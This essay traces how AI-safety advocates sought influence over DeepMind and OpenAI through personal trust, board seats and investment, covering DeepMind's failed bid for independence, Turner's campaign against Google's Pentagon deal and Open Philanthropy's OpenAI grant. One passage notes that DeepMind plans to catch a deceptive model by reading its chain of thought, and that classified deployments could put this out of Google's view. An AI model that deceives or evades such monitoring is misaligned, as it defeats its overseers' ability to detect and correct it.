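# Influencing AI lab leaders through personal relationships, and how it held up

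## What trust with lab leaders was supposed to achieve

From about 2010, a small number of researchers, donors and investors who feared that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control tried to make it safer by earning the trust of the people building it. They bought shares in young companies, advised founders, took board seats and joined the staff. This was relational influence, which means changing what an organisation does through the personal trust of its leaders, without the power to compel them. They focused on labs, the companies and nonprofits that build the most capable AI models.

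Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in San Francisco at the end of 2015, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise more money. People who had left OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021. All three labs aimed to build highly capable, general-purpose AI, and leading figures at each said in public that the technology could be dangerous, so an outsider who shared that worry already had some common ground with them.

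Those outsiders were few, and many of them knew one another. Their main centres were the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe, a political scientist who directed Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, described how a doctoral student and their supervisor ran into each other at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, neither having realised that the other cared about AI safety. Two years later, at a conference at Asilomar in California, the subject had research agendas and top labs working on it. The study of AI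 governance, which covers how people make decisions about AI and which institutions would help them decide well, was about two years behind. Dafoe's centre had almost a dozen people.

Money was also scarce. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), who ran the AI programme at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, put the chance that by 2036 AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did at more than 10%, yet saw few other funders entering the field. Open Philanthropy made what Dewey called "relationship-based grants" to academics. Its staff spent long hours talking with professors and students because the problems it cared about were unusual and hard to convey in a call for proposals. Dewey hoped the organisation's 2017 grant to OpenAI would similarly be an active partnership as well as a gift of money.

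Much of this community already worked through personal trust, so its members needed no special theory to extend the habit to the heads of labs. The theory came later, and Dafoe wrote one of its clearest statements.

### Dafoe's asset-decision model

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, set out a theory of impact, an account of how work should lead to a better outcome. Research first produces assets, and somebody later uses them to make an important decision well. That person might be an AI researcher, an activist, a chief executive, a general, a diplomat or a head of state. Some assets are expected products of research, such as technical solutions and strategic insights. Others are less obvious: a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative outlook, competent advisers with good motives, and the credibility, authority and connections that get those advisers a hearing.

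Dafoe contrasted this with a "product model", in which a funder pays for written answers to specific questions, as with research on a vaccine. For AI governance he guessed, without offering a calculation, that "perhaps ~80%" of the value lay outside the written product. Access to powerful people is only part of that share, which also includes training and placing junior researchers, the growth of the field, the prestige that good research gives to people with thoughtful views on long-term risk, and what the researchers learn. He expected the written product to matter more once a problem became urgent and well defined, for instance when somebody has to draft the constitution of a new institution. For technical safety research he put the product's share higher, though still under half.

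The reasoning was mostly about timing. Dafoe thought that any plan for international control of AI written many years in advance was almost sure to fail, because too much would depend on details nobody could foresee. The expertise of people who had spent years on the problem would stay useful longer, and they could write a plan when the moment came. His example was the attempt in 1945 and 1946 to put nuclear weapons under international control. The most serious proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, almost scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch, who took it to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concluded that experts must be ready to adapt what they know to the problem at hand, and must have "trusted access" to those with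 power "in the room".

The episode's outcome is less encouraging. Bush and Oppenheimer had about as much access as scientific advisers ever get, and it led to a good plan, but the plan failed. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, Dafoe put most of the blame on Stalin and the Soviet Union, whom no American adviser was in a position to persuade.

Dafoe thought that how much attention the labs deserved depended on what one expected AI to be, and he did not tell everyone to cultivate chief executives. Someone who expected a machine to overtake humanity, soon and quickly, should concentrate on the groups most likely to build it and help them to have the best culture, organisation and safety expertise. Someone who expected AI to spread through the economy as electricity did would find the risks, and the chances to reduce them, scattered across governments, armed forces and markets. Dafoe wanted a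 portfolio that covered both. But he observed that people whose main fear was human extinction often favoured the first picture, in which a handful of people at a few labs make the important decisions. Dafoe later joined DeepMind to lead its work on long-term AI strategy and governance.

### Daniel on structure and content

Max Daniel, another researcher in this community, offered some early criticism and distinguished between changing a lab's structure and changing its content. Structure is how the lab makes decisions, regardless of who makes them. It includes whether the lab is a nonprofit or a listed company, and who would vote, under what rules, on how to share an enormous profit. Content is what the people in the lab care about, especially how much the chief executive and their advisers care about the long-term future.

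Daniel expected any workable strategy to combine the two, and he understood the appeal of content, which is arguably easier to change. But the community's reliance on it struck him as very stark, and some of the reasons he heard for it seemed to ignore history. He thought people in institutions without ties to the labs were better placed to look for structural strategies, and that academic research in fields close to policy would be a decent way to get more of that thinking done.

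He also worried that closeness could bias advice, because people who work for a powerful organisation, or depend on its goodwill, have an incentive to reach conclusions that suit it. Daniel compared this to asking whether somebody troubled by British rule in India in the 1800s should have joined the colonial administration, or whether somebody who wants to limit the harm from fossil fuels should work in that industry. He thought a flat "no" was too confident, and so was the "yes" he often heard when the subject was AI.

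Daniel was most concerned about leaders who mean well, believe that they understand the situation better than anyone else, and wrongly conclude that they and their company should therefore keep as much control as possible. Outsiders can, at least in principle, tell well-meaning people from sadists or people who only want to get rich, but this mistake is much harder to recognise. Daniel allowed that leaders who reason this way would sometimes be right. The difficulty for anyone who relies on personal trust is that sincerity and a good grasp of the arguments would earn that trust, and a leader making this mistake could have plenty of both.

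Daniel thought a significant share of people should work with the labs. He doubted that policy for advanced AI would need much new theory, and he thought working on OpenAI's policy team, or even helping Facebook resist a break-up, would prepare somebody better than academic game theory.

Later career advice was more cautious about joining a lab to influence it. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit, recommended some safety jobs at labs very highly in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). But a version updated in 2024 said that wanting to influence a lab's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join. It warned that colleagues can shift a person's views through social influence alone, and that high pay and rewards for staying keep some people in jobs they think they should leave.

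### Four steps from access to a kept promise

Neither Dafoe nor Daniel traced the route from a friendship to a safer lab, but it has at least four steps:

1. **Access.** Somebody who worries about AI comes to know a lab's leader well enough to get a hearing.
2. **Persuasion.** The leader agrees to what that person asks.
3. **Tenure.** The leader is still in charge when the matter comes up for decision.
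4. **Survival.** The leader keeps to the agreement when keeping it has become expensive.

Whether a lab leader's agreement survives pressure depends heavily on what the adviser asked for. It is less likely to last if keeping it would lose the lab money, speed or control. A rich lab gives up very little by hiring a few safety researchers, but it can lose a great deal by delaying a product or giving an outside body the power to stop one. A promise to go slowly is easy to keep while a lab has no rivals and nothing to sell, and becomes hard once it has both. Dafoe described how intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners on safety and on any other value that gets in the way of winning. Hassabis evidently knew this, since Dafoe was already quoting him in 2018 on the need to avoid a "harmful race to the finish". The remark is good evidence that he was persuaded of the danger, but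 very weak evidence that his commitment would survive competition.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an adviser has an 80% chance of gaining access. Given access, the chance of persuading the leader is 50%; given persuasion, the chance that the leader stays in charge is 50%; and if all of that goes well, the agreement has a 30% chance of surviving once it becomes costly. The chance that the whole effort works is then

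0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06,

or 6%. An adviser who thought only about access and persuasion would put it at 40%. Those are also the steps that an adviser can watch succeeding, since the meetings take place and the leader agrees. Tenure and survival, which may come years later, turn the 40% into 6%.

| Change to the invented numbers | Chance that the effort works |
|---|---|
| No change | 6% |
| Access becomes certain | 7.5% |
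| Access and persuasion both become certain | 15% |
| Survival doubles, from 30% to 60% | 12% |
| Tenure and survival both become certain | 40% |

Guaranteeing access adds only 1.5 percentage points, because access was already likely. Improving the weakest steps helps most, so somebody who thinks that lab leaders are hard to persuade but reliable afterwards would reach the opposite conclusion. If the agreement is certain to survive because it never requires the lab to give anything up, the 6% becomes 20%. The steps also affect one another, since a leader who slows a lab down for the sake of safety may lose the job for doing so.

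An adviser can improve the odds by using a leader's trust, while it lasts, to get promises written into a charter or contract. The adviser then depends less on the leader staying in post, and the promises are harder to break quietly. But binding rules are themselves a lot to ask of a leader, because they mean giving up control.

Another way to raise the chance of success is to hold fallback power, which is the ability to act when persuasion fails, such as by voting, suing, regulating, withholding money or resigning with others. If fallback power turned one in five of the example's 94 failures per 100 attempts into successes (again an invented figure), the overall chance of success would rise from 6% to about 25%. Fallback power probably also helps with persuasion, since a leader has more reason to listen to somebody who can do something about a refusal.

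### The case for quiet work today

Some people still defend quiet insider work, though they often have modest hopes for it. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that a "neutral, trusted technical advisor" can have a lot of influence on senior decision-makers. Nanda argued that such an advisor has to call out scaremongering, or nobody will listen when something really is wrong. He gave his own manager, Rohin Shah, as an example.

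Nanda's main argument is that a large company does not act like one person with one aim. Many useful safety measures go undone because everyone is busy, and nobody would mind if a safety team took them on. Before a new method goes into a product, the people in charge want to know whether it works, whether it makes the model worse for ordinary users, what it costs to run and how much engineering it needs. A team that has already written the code has a fair chance of getting its method adopted. Nanda's case is convincing for requests like these, which take little effort from the company. It is a poorer guide to what happens when safety threatens something the company badly wants. For that, Nanda himself emphasized written frameworks in which a lab names danger thresholds in advance and says it will have protections ready when a model reaches them. In Daniel's terms, this moves from content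 towards structure.

In the same interview, Rob Wiblin raised with Nanda the more sceptical view of Beth Barnes, who founded METR, an independent nonprofit that tests AI models. Barnes had seen many technical people join labs hoping to steer big decisions, then spend most of their time on research and often lack the skills to build agreement inside a large organisation. Nanda thought there was some truth in this. He said that most people who improve safety at DeepMind do not try to steer the company. They supply evidence and working code to a few senior colleagues who deal with the rest of it.

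*Ten people on the inside* argues more modestly that even ten safety staff with a tiny budget could substantially reduce the risk their company poses if they were very thoughtful about it, and that sympathetic outsiders could do research for them to use. *Let's have more partial insiders* focuses on non-employees who have some of the advantages of employees, such as access to unreleased models or a direct line to the chief executive. Their great advantage over employees is that they can criticise the lab openly, and the essay argues that people overestimate how much access they would lose by doing so. That may well be true of technical collaborations, but it is less clear for someone whose whole influence depends on one leader's goodwill.

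In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours tells lab employees that their influence "may disappear soon". It credits OpenAI staff with winning commitments from the company about its political activities, but those employees had raised their concerns in public as well as in private, so the episode doesn't show whether private persuasion alone would have worked.

By October 2026, the most visible pressure from inside the labs came through open protest. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers who attacked company strategy online and signed public letters, one of which was signed by more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These researchers have leverage because few people can do their work. *Researchers United?*, a Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist, cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the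 world know how to make a state-of-the-art model. Even a chief executive who doesn't trust or like such people has reason to fear them leaving together. The early advisers and donors mostly had much less of this fallback power.

### Five questions for each case

A lab that grants only cheap requests can look open to persuasion for years, so friendly meetings and small concessions prove little on their own. Seven episodes test the theory better, beginning with DeepMind's first investors and ending with OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026. The same five questions apply to each:

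1. Who had access to the lab's leaders?
2. What did they ask for?
3. What would it have cost the leader to agree?
4. What happened?
5. What power did they have if persuasion failed?

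## DeepMind: concerned investors, founders and Google, 2010 to 2026

DeepMind is the earliest of the seven cases, and its founders needed less persuading than almost anyone that AI could be dangerous. In 2011 Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, told an interviewer on the forum LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Hassabis took the danger seriously enough to make safety a condition of selling the company. Outsiders who shared the worry therefore easily got a hearing. The harder relationship began in 2014, when the founders became Google employees and had to persuade their new employer.

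### Investors who wanted a voice

Outsiders worried about advanced AI helped DeepMind find its first investors. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, whose firm then backed them. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype and had come to fear advanced AI through Yudkowsky's writing, also invested and advised the founders. Tallinn later corrected the size of his stake to about 1%.

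Tallinn wanted a voice in the company, and he wanted to displace investors who worried less than he did. Whether an investor displaces others depends on how many other people want to invest. If a funding round is full, a worried investor's money replaces somebody else's and the lab ends up no richer, but if buyers are scarce, it pays for AI research that might not otherwise have happened. Few investors in 2010 and 2011 wanted a company that had no product and aimed to build general intelligence, so Tallinn's money probably replaced some other investment and also paid for some additional research.

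Tallinn's influence was also fragile. It depended on the founders' respect for him, because a 1% shareholder cannot block a sale or remove a chief executive. He stopped being a shareholder when Google bought the company. His effect is also hard to judge, because Legg would surely have pushed for safety research without him.

In a 2023 interview with Semafor about his investments in AI companies, which by then included Anthropic, Tallinn said the strategy had failed. That spring he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, asking labs to pause training more powerful models for six months.

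Elon Musk also invested in DeepMind, and later said he did so more to keep an eye on AI than to make a return. Unlike Tallinn, he had enough money to act on his own if he disliked what he saw. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Musk tried to put together a bid for DeepMind when he learned that Google wanted it, but Google bought the company.

### What Google agreed to in 2014

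Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million or so, and the founders got two safety conditions. The first was a ban on military use. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that no DeepMind technology would serve "military or intelligence purposes". The second was outside oversight. Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article for the Economist's magazine 1843, that the companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. It gave an ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, that DeepMind might build.

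The founders were in a strong position when they asked for this, because they could refuse to sell and Facebook was also interested in the company. Google had to give up almost nothing at the time, since DeepMind had no military customers and general AI was a remote prospect. Google would have to give up something substantial only if the technology worked.

By then the founders would have much less power. As the theory recommends, they had turned a buyer's goodwill into written terms while they still had leverage. But the contract was between their company and its future owner, and a subsidiary is badly placed to sue its parent. Neither company published the agreement, so outsiders could not tell who was entitled to enforce it.

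### One meeting at SpaceX

The oversight board met in August 2015 at the California headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and did not meet again. Hassabis and Suleyman attended with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and Eric Schmidt, its chairman. The outsiders included Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Suleyman warned of a popular revolt if AI took away people's work.

Musk hosted DeepMind's overseers in August 2015 and, according to Isaacson, came away convinced that the exercise was a sham and that Google's leaders had no intention of accepting limits. He was not a neutral judge, because he had already agreed to help start a competitor. Emails disclosed through his later lawsuit against OpenAI show that Sam Altman suggested to him in May that somebody other than Google should build advanced AI first. In June Altman sent him a plan for a new laboratory with safety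 as a central requirement, and Musk agreed to it.

OpenAI launched that December, with Musk as a co-chair and Hoffman and Thiel among its announced backers. To DeepMind, this looked like a betrayal, because people it had trusted with a view of its work were now funding a rival. The launch also gave Google a good reason to distrust any second board of outsiders.

Besides the personal quarrel, outside oversight of DeepMind faced a general problem. In 2015 the outsiders who knew and cared enough about advanced AI to supervise the company were largely the same people who might fund another lab. An oversight board could have required its members to stay out of the AI business, but that would have excluded some of the most interested candidates.

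Musk had gone from trying to influence a lab to creating another one, a fallback very few people have. The new lab made Google's control of the field less likely. It also gave DeepMind a serious competitor, so DeepMind would risk losing more ground by keeping any later promise to go slowly.

### Project Mario

With the board gone, Hassabis and Suleyman tried to change who controlled DeepMind. The effort, known internally as Project Mario, lasted about six years. The fullest account is a chapter of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which also appeared in the magazine Colossus. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also interviewed rivals, business partners and an estranged co-founder. The book is therefore strong on what Hassabis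 wanted and believed, but probably less clear about Google's reasons. Parmy Olson's May 2021 report in the Wall Street Journal is a useful check on it because it draws on people involved in the talks.

In August 2015 Google announced a reorganisation under a new parent company, Alphabet, which would place some businesses beside Google instead of inside it. DeepMind's founders hoped this would let DeepMind become one of those businesses, with its own governance. They proposed a "3-3-3" board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent outsiders. Either company would have needed the support of at least two outsiders to outvote the other.

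Hassabis took the case to Page, the senior executive he was closest to. Page had wanted DeepMind for its long-range ambitions and, as Alphabet's chief executive, had the authority to consider an arrangement that an ordinary manager would reject. But Page was withdrawing from daily business. Sundar Pichai had taken over Google in 2015, and in December 2019 he also replaced Page as head of Alphabet. Pichai had made AI the centre of Google's plans, so he saw DeepMind as part of the main business, while Page had seen it as one of several adventurous projects.

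The proposed legal form changed during the talks. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, according to Olson, DeepMind's leaders told employees that they planned to separate from Google and become a "global interest company", a term that described their purpose but had no legal standing. They later settled on a company limited by guarantee, a British structure that has no shareholders and is used by many charities. Alphabet would keep funding the research and receive an exclusive licence to the results, provided that it kept DeepMind's technology out of weapons and surveillance. DeepMind also drew up a shortlist of outsiders for a review board, and one person who saw it told Olson that it included Barack Obama.

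In 2018 the founders presented their plan to Alphabet's board but did not win independence. DeepMind registered new companies in 2019 to prepare for a split, and in 2020 the two sides were still working through details such as whether they would share computer code. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that Google had ended the talks. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

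Google's refusal is easy to understand, because this was by far the most expensive request anyone made of it in this case. DeepMind lost about £477 million before tax in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. The founders were asking a listed company to keep funding losses on that scale while giving up ownership of a technology on which its future might depend. An exclusive licence would have preserved much of the commercial value, but somebody else would have interpreted its limits.

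The founders had little leverage over Google. They could leave, and many of their researchers might have followed, but they would have needed huge amounts of money and computing power from elsewhere. The New York Times reported in 2023 that when the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised pay and share awards for them and their staff, and they stayed. This suggests that Google feared losing them, and it shows how a company can answer such a threat without giving up any control.

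One of Olson's sources said that the ethics board promised in 2014 had never existed or convened. That is hard to reconcile with the meeting at SpaceX, unless that meeting counts as a trial run. Either way, seven years after the sale DeepMind had no independent body with power over its most important work.

Hassabis told Mallaby, in remarks that Turner quotes, that he had at first wanted safety arrangements that were "trustless", meaning they would work whether or not the people involved were trustworthy. This experience led him to focus instead on building "trust that was actually useful" and on being part of the discussion when a safety question came up. He objected to a governance board because he thought it "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch".

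The SpaceX meeting gives that objection some force. In the longer essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner replies that an executive at the table faces the same crunch with less transparency and worse incentives, including shares in the company and ties to colleagues. Turner also points out that Hassabis came to prefer personal trust only after Google had turned down the alternative. The preference may be sincere, but the timing is a reason to be careful about treating it as a lesson he drew freely.

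### The health reviewers

One DeepMind oversight body did meet regularly and criticise the company in public. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of outside reviewers for its health business, led by Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament. The business needed credibility because it had obtained the records of about 1.6 million patients from the Royal Free hospital trust in London to build Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free had broken the law by the way it shared the records.

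The reviewers could examine the company's work and publish what they found. In their second annual report, in 2018, they pressed DeepMind on how it would make money from health care and how far it could resist its parent company. That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move into a new division, Google Health. The panel, which existed to review a British business run by DeepMind, ended.

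Google moved the work to another part of the organisation, and the reviewers had no power to stop it. It did not need to overrule them or dispute their reports. DeepMind had created the panel voluntarily, so the panel could last only as long as DeepMind ran the work it reviewed.

### From adviser to employee

Dafoe's own career followed his theory. While at Oxford he informally advised Hassabis and Legg, and in 2021, the year Google ended the talks on independence, he joined DeepMind. The move fit his asset-decision model because important decisions about AI would come up often there.

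The clearest product of that access is DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a written policy of the kind Nanda emphasised, which Dafoe introduced with Anca Dragan and Helen King in May 2024. But it is DeepMind's own policy, and the company can revise it. Dafoe had helped DeepMind prepare for dangers its leaders already wanted to avoid, so his work does not show whether an inside adviser could have stopped a deal the parent company wanted.

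### The military promise under pressure

For several years after the 2014 sale, employee pressure and public commitments reinforced Google's promise to keep DeepMind's technology out of military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, several resigned, and Google gave up the contract. The company then published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. DeepMind, Hassabis, Legg and Google's Jeff Dean signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

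These commitments had some effect when keeping them was expensive. Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2018, and Turner attributes the decision to the principles. Google cited them at the time, but also said it lacked certifications for part of the work.

The protection then weakened. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reports that in May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts. They also wanted an investigation into military customers' use of DeepMind technology and a new governance body. Months later Google had taken no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of new AI principles, which no longer contained the bans on weapons and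 surveillance. He said in a later interview that nothing about the principles had changed. Turner is right that this cannot be true of what Google had promised not to build.

Early in 2026 the US Department of War, as the government now calls the Pentagon, pressed AI companies to supply their models for "all lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. Google could therefore see what might happen to a company that refused.

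### Turner's campaign inside Google

Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had started trying that January to end Google's cloud sales to immigration agencies, after federal agents shot two people dead. When he read that Google was close to a Pentagon agreement, he turned to stopping it. Google had ignored petitions before, and he doubted that it would miss even 100 ordinary engineers, but he thought losing a few people who were very hard to replace might matter. He settled on Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, because he thought Dean's departure would be a disaster for the company.

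The choice to rely on one man also reflected a worry that a larger group could be split. If several senior people threatened to resign together, Google could offer some of them enormous bonuses to stay. Once a few accepted, the rest would wonder whether anyone else was serious. Relying on one man avoided that risk, but it also left everything to his decision.

Turner wrote directly to Dean, who suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud. None of them answered, but Dean agreed to lunch. Meanwhile, about 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to act. Dean also signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, publicly departing from Google's silence. Turner had recruited 8 of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed the brief.

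The New York Times reported in March, in a passage that Turner's essay reproduces, that signatures on the brief had added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about Google. These officials remembered Maven and feared the company might back out again. The brief was a public action by employees with a history of successful protest behind it, and it probably did more to slow the deal than any private conversation Turner describes.

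Inside Google, senior managers kept telling Turner not to worry, saying that the leaders shared his concerns and would never sign such terms. He circulated a memo predicting that they would, citing Google's government business, its exposure to competition cases and its record of giving way when less was at stake. The memo changed few minds, as far as he could tell, but its prediction was correct.

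He then used his holiday to write a 25-page counteroffer, with advice from experts in military and surveillance law. It would have banned targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, with two seats for Google Cloud, would advise on contracts and could delay a deal by up to ten days. Pichai could overrule it, but any override would appear in an annual report to all of Google's AI staff. Anyone who wanted to abolish the body would have to give notice and disclose its unresolved findings.

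Turner's plan gave the reviewers no veto and relied on embarrassment to make a bad decision harder. He included a right of appeal to Alphabet's board as something to bargain away. The chief scientist would appoint the reviewers, so the plan still depended on one trusted person at the start. The contract terms were the most demanding part. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected them, in which case Google would have had to walk away from the deal.

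At lunch on 17 March, Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body. Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Turner offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but the senior staff did not reply.

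On 27 April, more than 600 employees publicly asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google signed the agreement within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 that night. Under the agreement, certain uses "should not" happen, wording that Turner reads as having no legal force. Its limits were reportedly weaker than those in OpenAI's contract. He left on 9 June without another job.

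Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that such a threat would surely have won at least one binding term. This is a reasonable guess, but Google might not have believed the threat, or might have decided that a quarrel with the government would be worse than losing its chief scientist. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Hassabis argued against the deal in private. The account is Turner's alone, and he writes as somebody whose plan failed. Still, a researcher with no special rank reached both Dean and the chief executive of DeepMind, and this led to no visible change in the contract.

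Turner had also looked for help outside the company. At a conference in Paris in February, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, agreed to seek a statement from the association he led and promised to poll its members. By Turner's account, neither the statement nor the poll appeared, and his later requests for private introductions at Google went unanswered. An organiser had at first told him that the association could not act before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, but Google did not sign for another two months.

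### Google's defence and the departures that followed

Google's side of the argument comes mainly from Hassabis and from what managers told staff. Hassabis said that Google had to work with democratic governments and that it judged projects by whether their benefits substantially outweighed the harms. Turner objects that Google cannot weigh the harms of uses it will never hear about. In Google's favour, he reports that it stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. The review process could evidently stop a project whose purpose was obvious in advance, but this protection is narrower than the one DeepMind's founders had negotiated.

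Managers also reassured employees that the military would get access only through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Turner suspects that for classified work this means running Gemini on isolated government machines, where Google could not monitor its use. If so, the arrangement would also affect safety, because DeepMind's plans for catching a deceptive model rely on reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. On a classified network, only military staff could read it, and Turner doubts that they would be trained to do so by default.

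Few people resigned over the agreement. TechRadar's *Google management has lost its moral compass* describes a letter in which René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, called his departure "unavoidable". Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, stopped working the day after news of the deal and resigned in October. Dean had left by early August, three months after the signing and too late to influence the terms. Turner welcomed Dean's departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge, but noted that no public information tied it to the Pentagon.

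Other employees sought power that did not depend on one executive. DeepMind staff turned to a union in May, and one researcher told Fortune (2026) that they hoped for a place in ethics reviews or even on Alphabet's board. Current and former employees said layoffs and the company's spending on AI had left them with less bargaining power than they had at the time of Maven.

In the summer of 2026 Hassabis proposed a different form of outside control: a standards body within the US government to oversee the companies that build the most advanced models, based on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the proposal, discusses it alongside Turner's resignation and calls the fate of the 2014 condition "a cautionary tale". A public regulator would at least not owe its existence to Google. But the US government was also a customer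 of the labs, and had asked them to drop their limits on military use.

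## Open Philanthropy's grant and seat on the OpenAI board, 2017 to 2021

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, which gave Open Philanthropy a firmer position there than Tallinn had held at DeepMind. Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, which got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. As a director, Karnofsky had a vote, as did Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

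### The terms and the reasoning

The fullest account of the deal is Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), which OpenAI staff reviewed before publication. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million, $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Open Philanthropy received no equity. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this much broader proposal.

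Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, and wrote that the case for the grant depended on it. It wanted to be close to a lab that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the field and employed some of its best researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit that description best. DeepMind already belonged to Google, which didn't need donations, so a grant was more realistic as a way to gain a role at OpenAI.

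Open Philanthropy hoped its involvement would make safety research more respectable, improve safety researchers' career prospects, and give it a part in policy discussions if transformative AI looked close. It found planning ten or more years ahead very hard, and thought a close relationship with OpenAI would let it react to whatever happened. Dafoe made much the same case for trusted advisers three years later. Part of Open Philanthropy's reasoning depended on transformative AI arriving within 20 years, in which case it thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

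Open Philanthropy justified the size of the grant by saying that it would invest a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect. It was usually wary of providing too much of an organisation's budget, because the recipient could come to depend on its funder and answer mainly to it. Open Philanthropy was less worried about this with OpenAI, which had other donors. But OpenAI also had little reason to fear losing a grant it could manage without, so threatening to withdraw funding would have given Karnofsky little leverage if persuasion failed.

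### What Karnofsky planned to ask for

Karnofsky expected to visit OpenAI about once a week for staff meetings and other discussions. He planned to argue for three things:

- research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as far as there was promising work to do
- intensive analysis of the policy problems that AI might cause
- high-quality basic research

Altman could agree to all of this without giving up much. OpenAI had no product to delay in 2017, and it already employed people who wanted to do alignment research. Karnofsky's list did not include a limit on how fast OpenAI built more capable systems, or a right for anyone outside to stop it. He may have expected to make harder requests once he had earned some trust, but Open Philanthropy did not say what he would do if OpenAI's leaders turned him down. It also did not name the director who would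 share the oversight role, or explain what the two could do if they objected.

When OpenAI launched, it wanted to spread AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought it might be necessary to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By March 2017 OpenAI had written that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technology private when there were safety concerns. Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them, though it said it would not be surprised by new ones. OpenAI had begun to move towards caution about publishing before Karnofsky joined its board, so its later caution is weak evidence of his influence.

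### Friends, housemates and advisers

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both researchers were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, which had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which labs best met its criteria. Some of the advice behind the grant may therefore well have come from OpenAI employees, and disclosing the connections would not have made that advice independent. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI labs and safety groups.

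Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei in August 2017, and she joined OpenAI the following year. For more than two years he helped oversee an organisation where his wife and brother-in-law held senior jobs. He probably understood OpenAI better than most part-time directors, but he was badly placed to judge its safety work impartially, since his relatives managed some of it.

Christiano later left OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that now governs OpenAI's business, has since appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security.

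### Hoffman's objection

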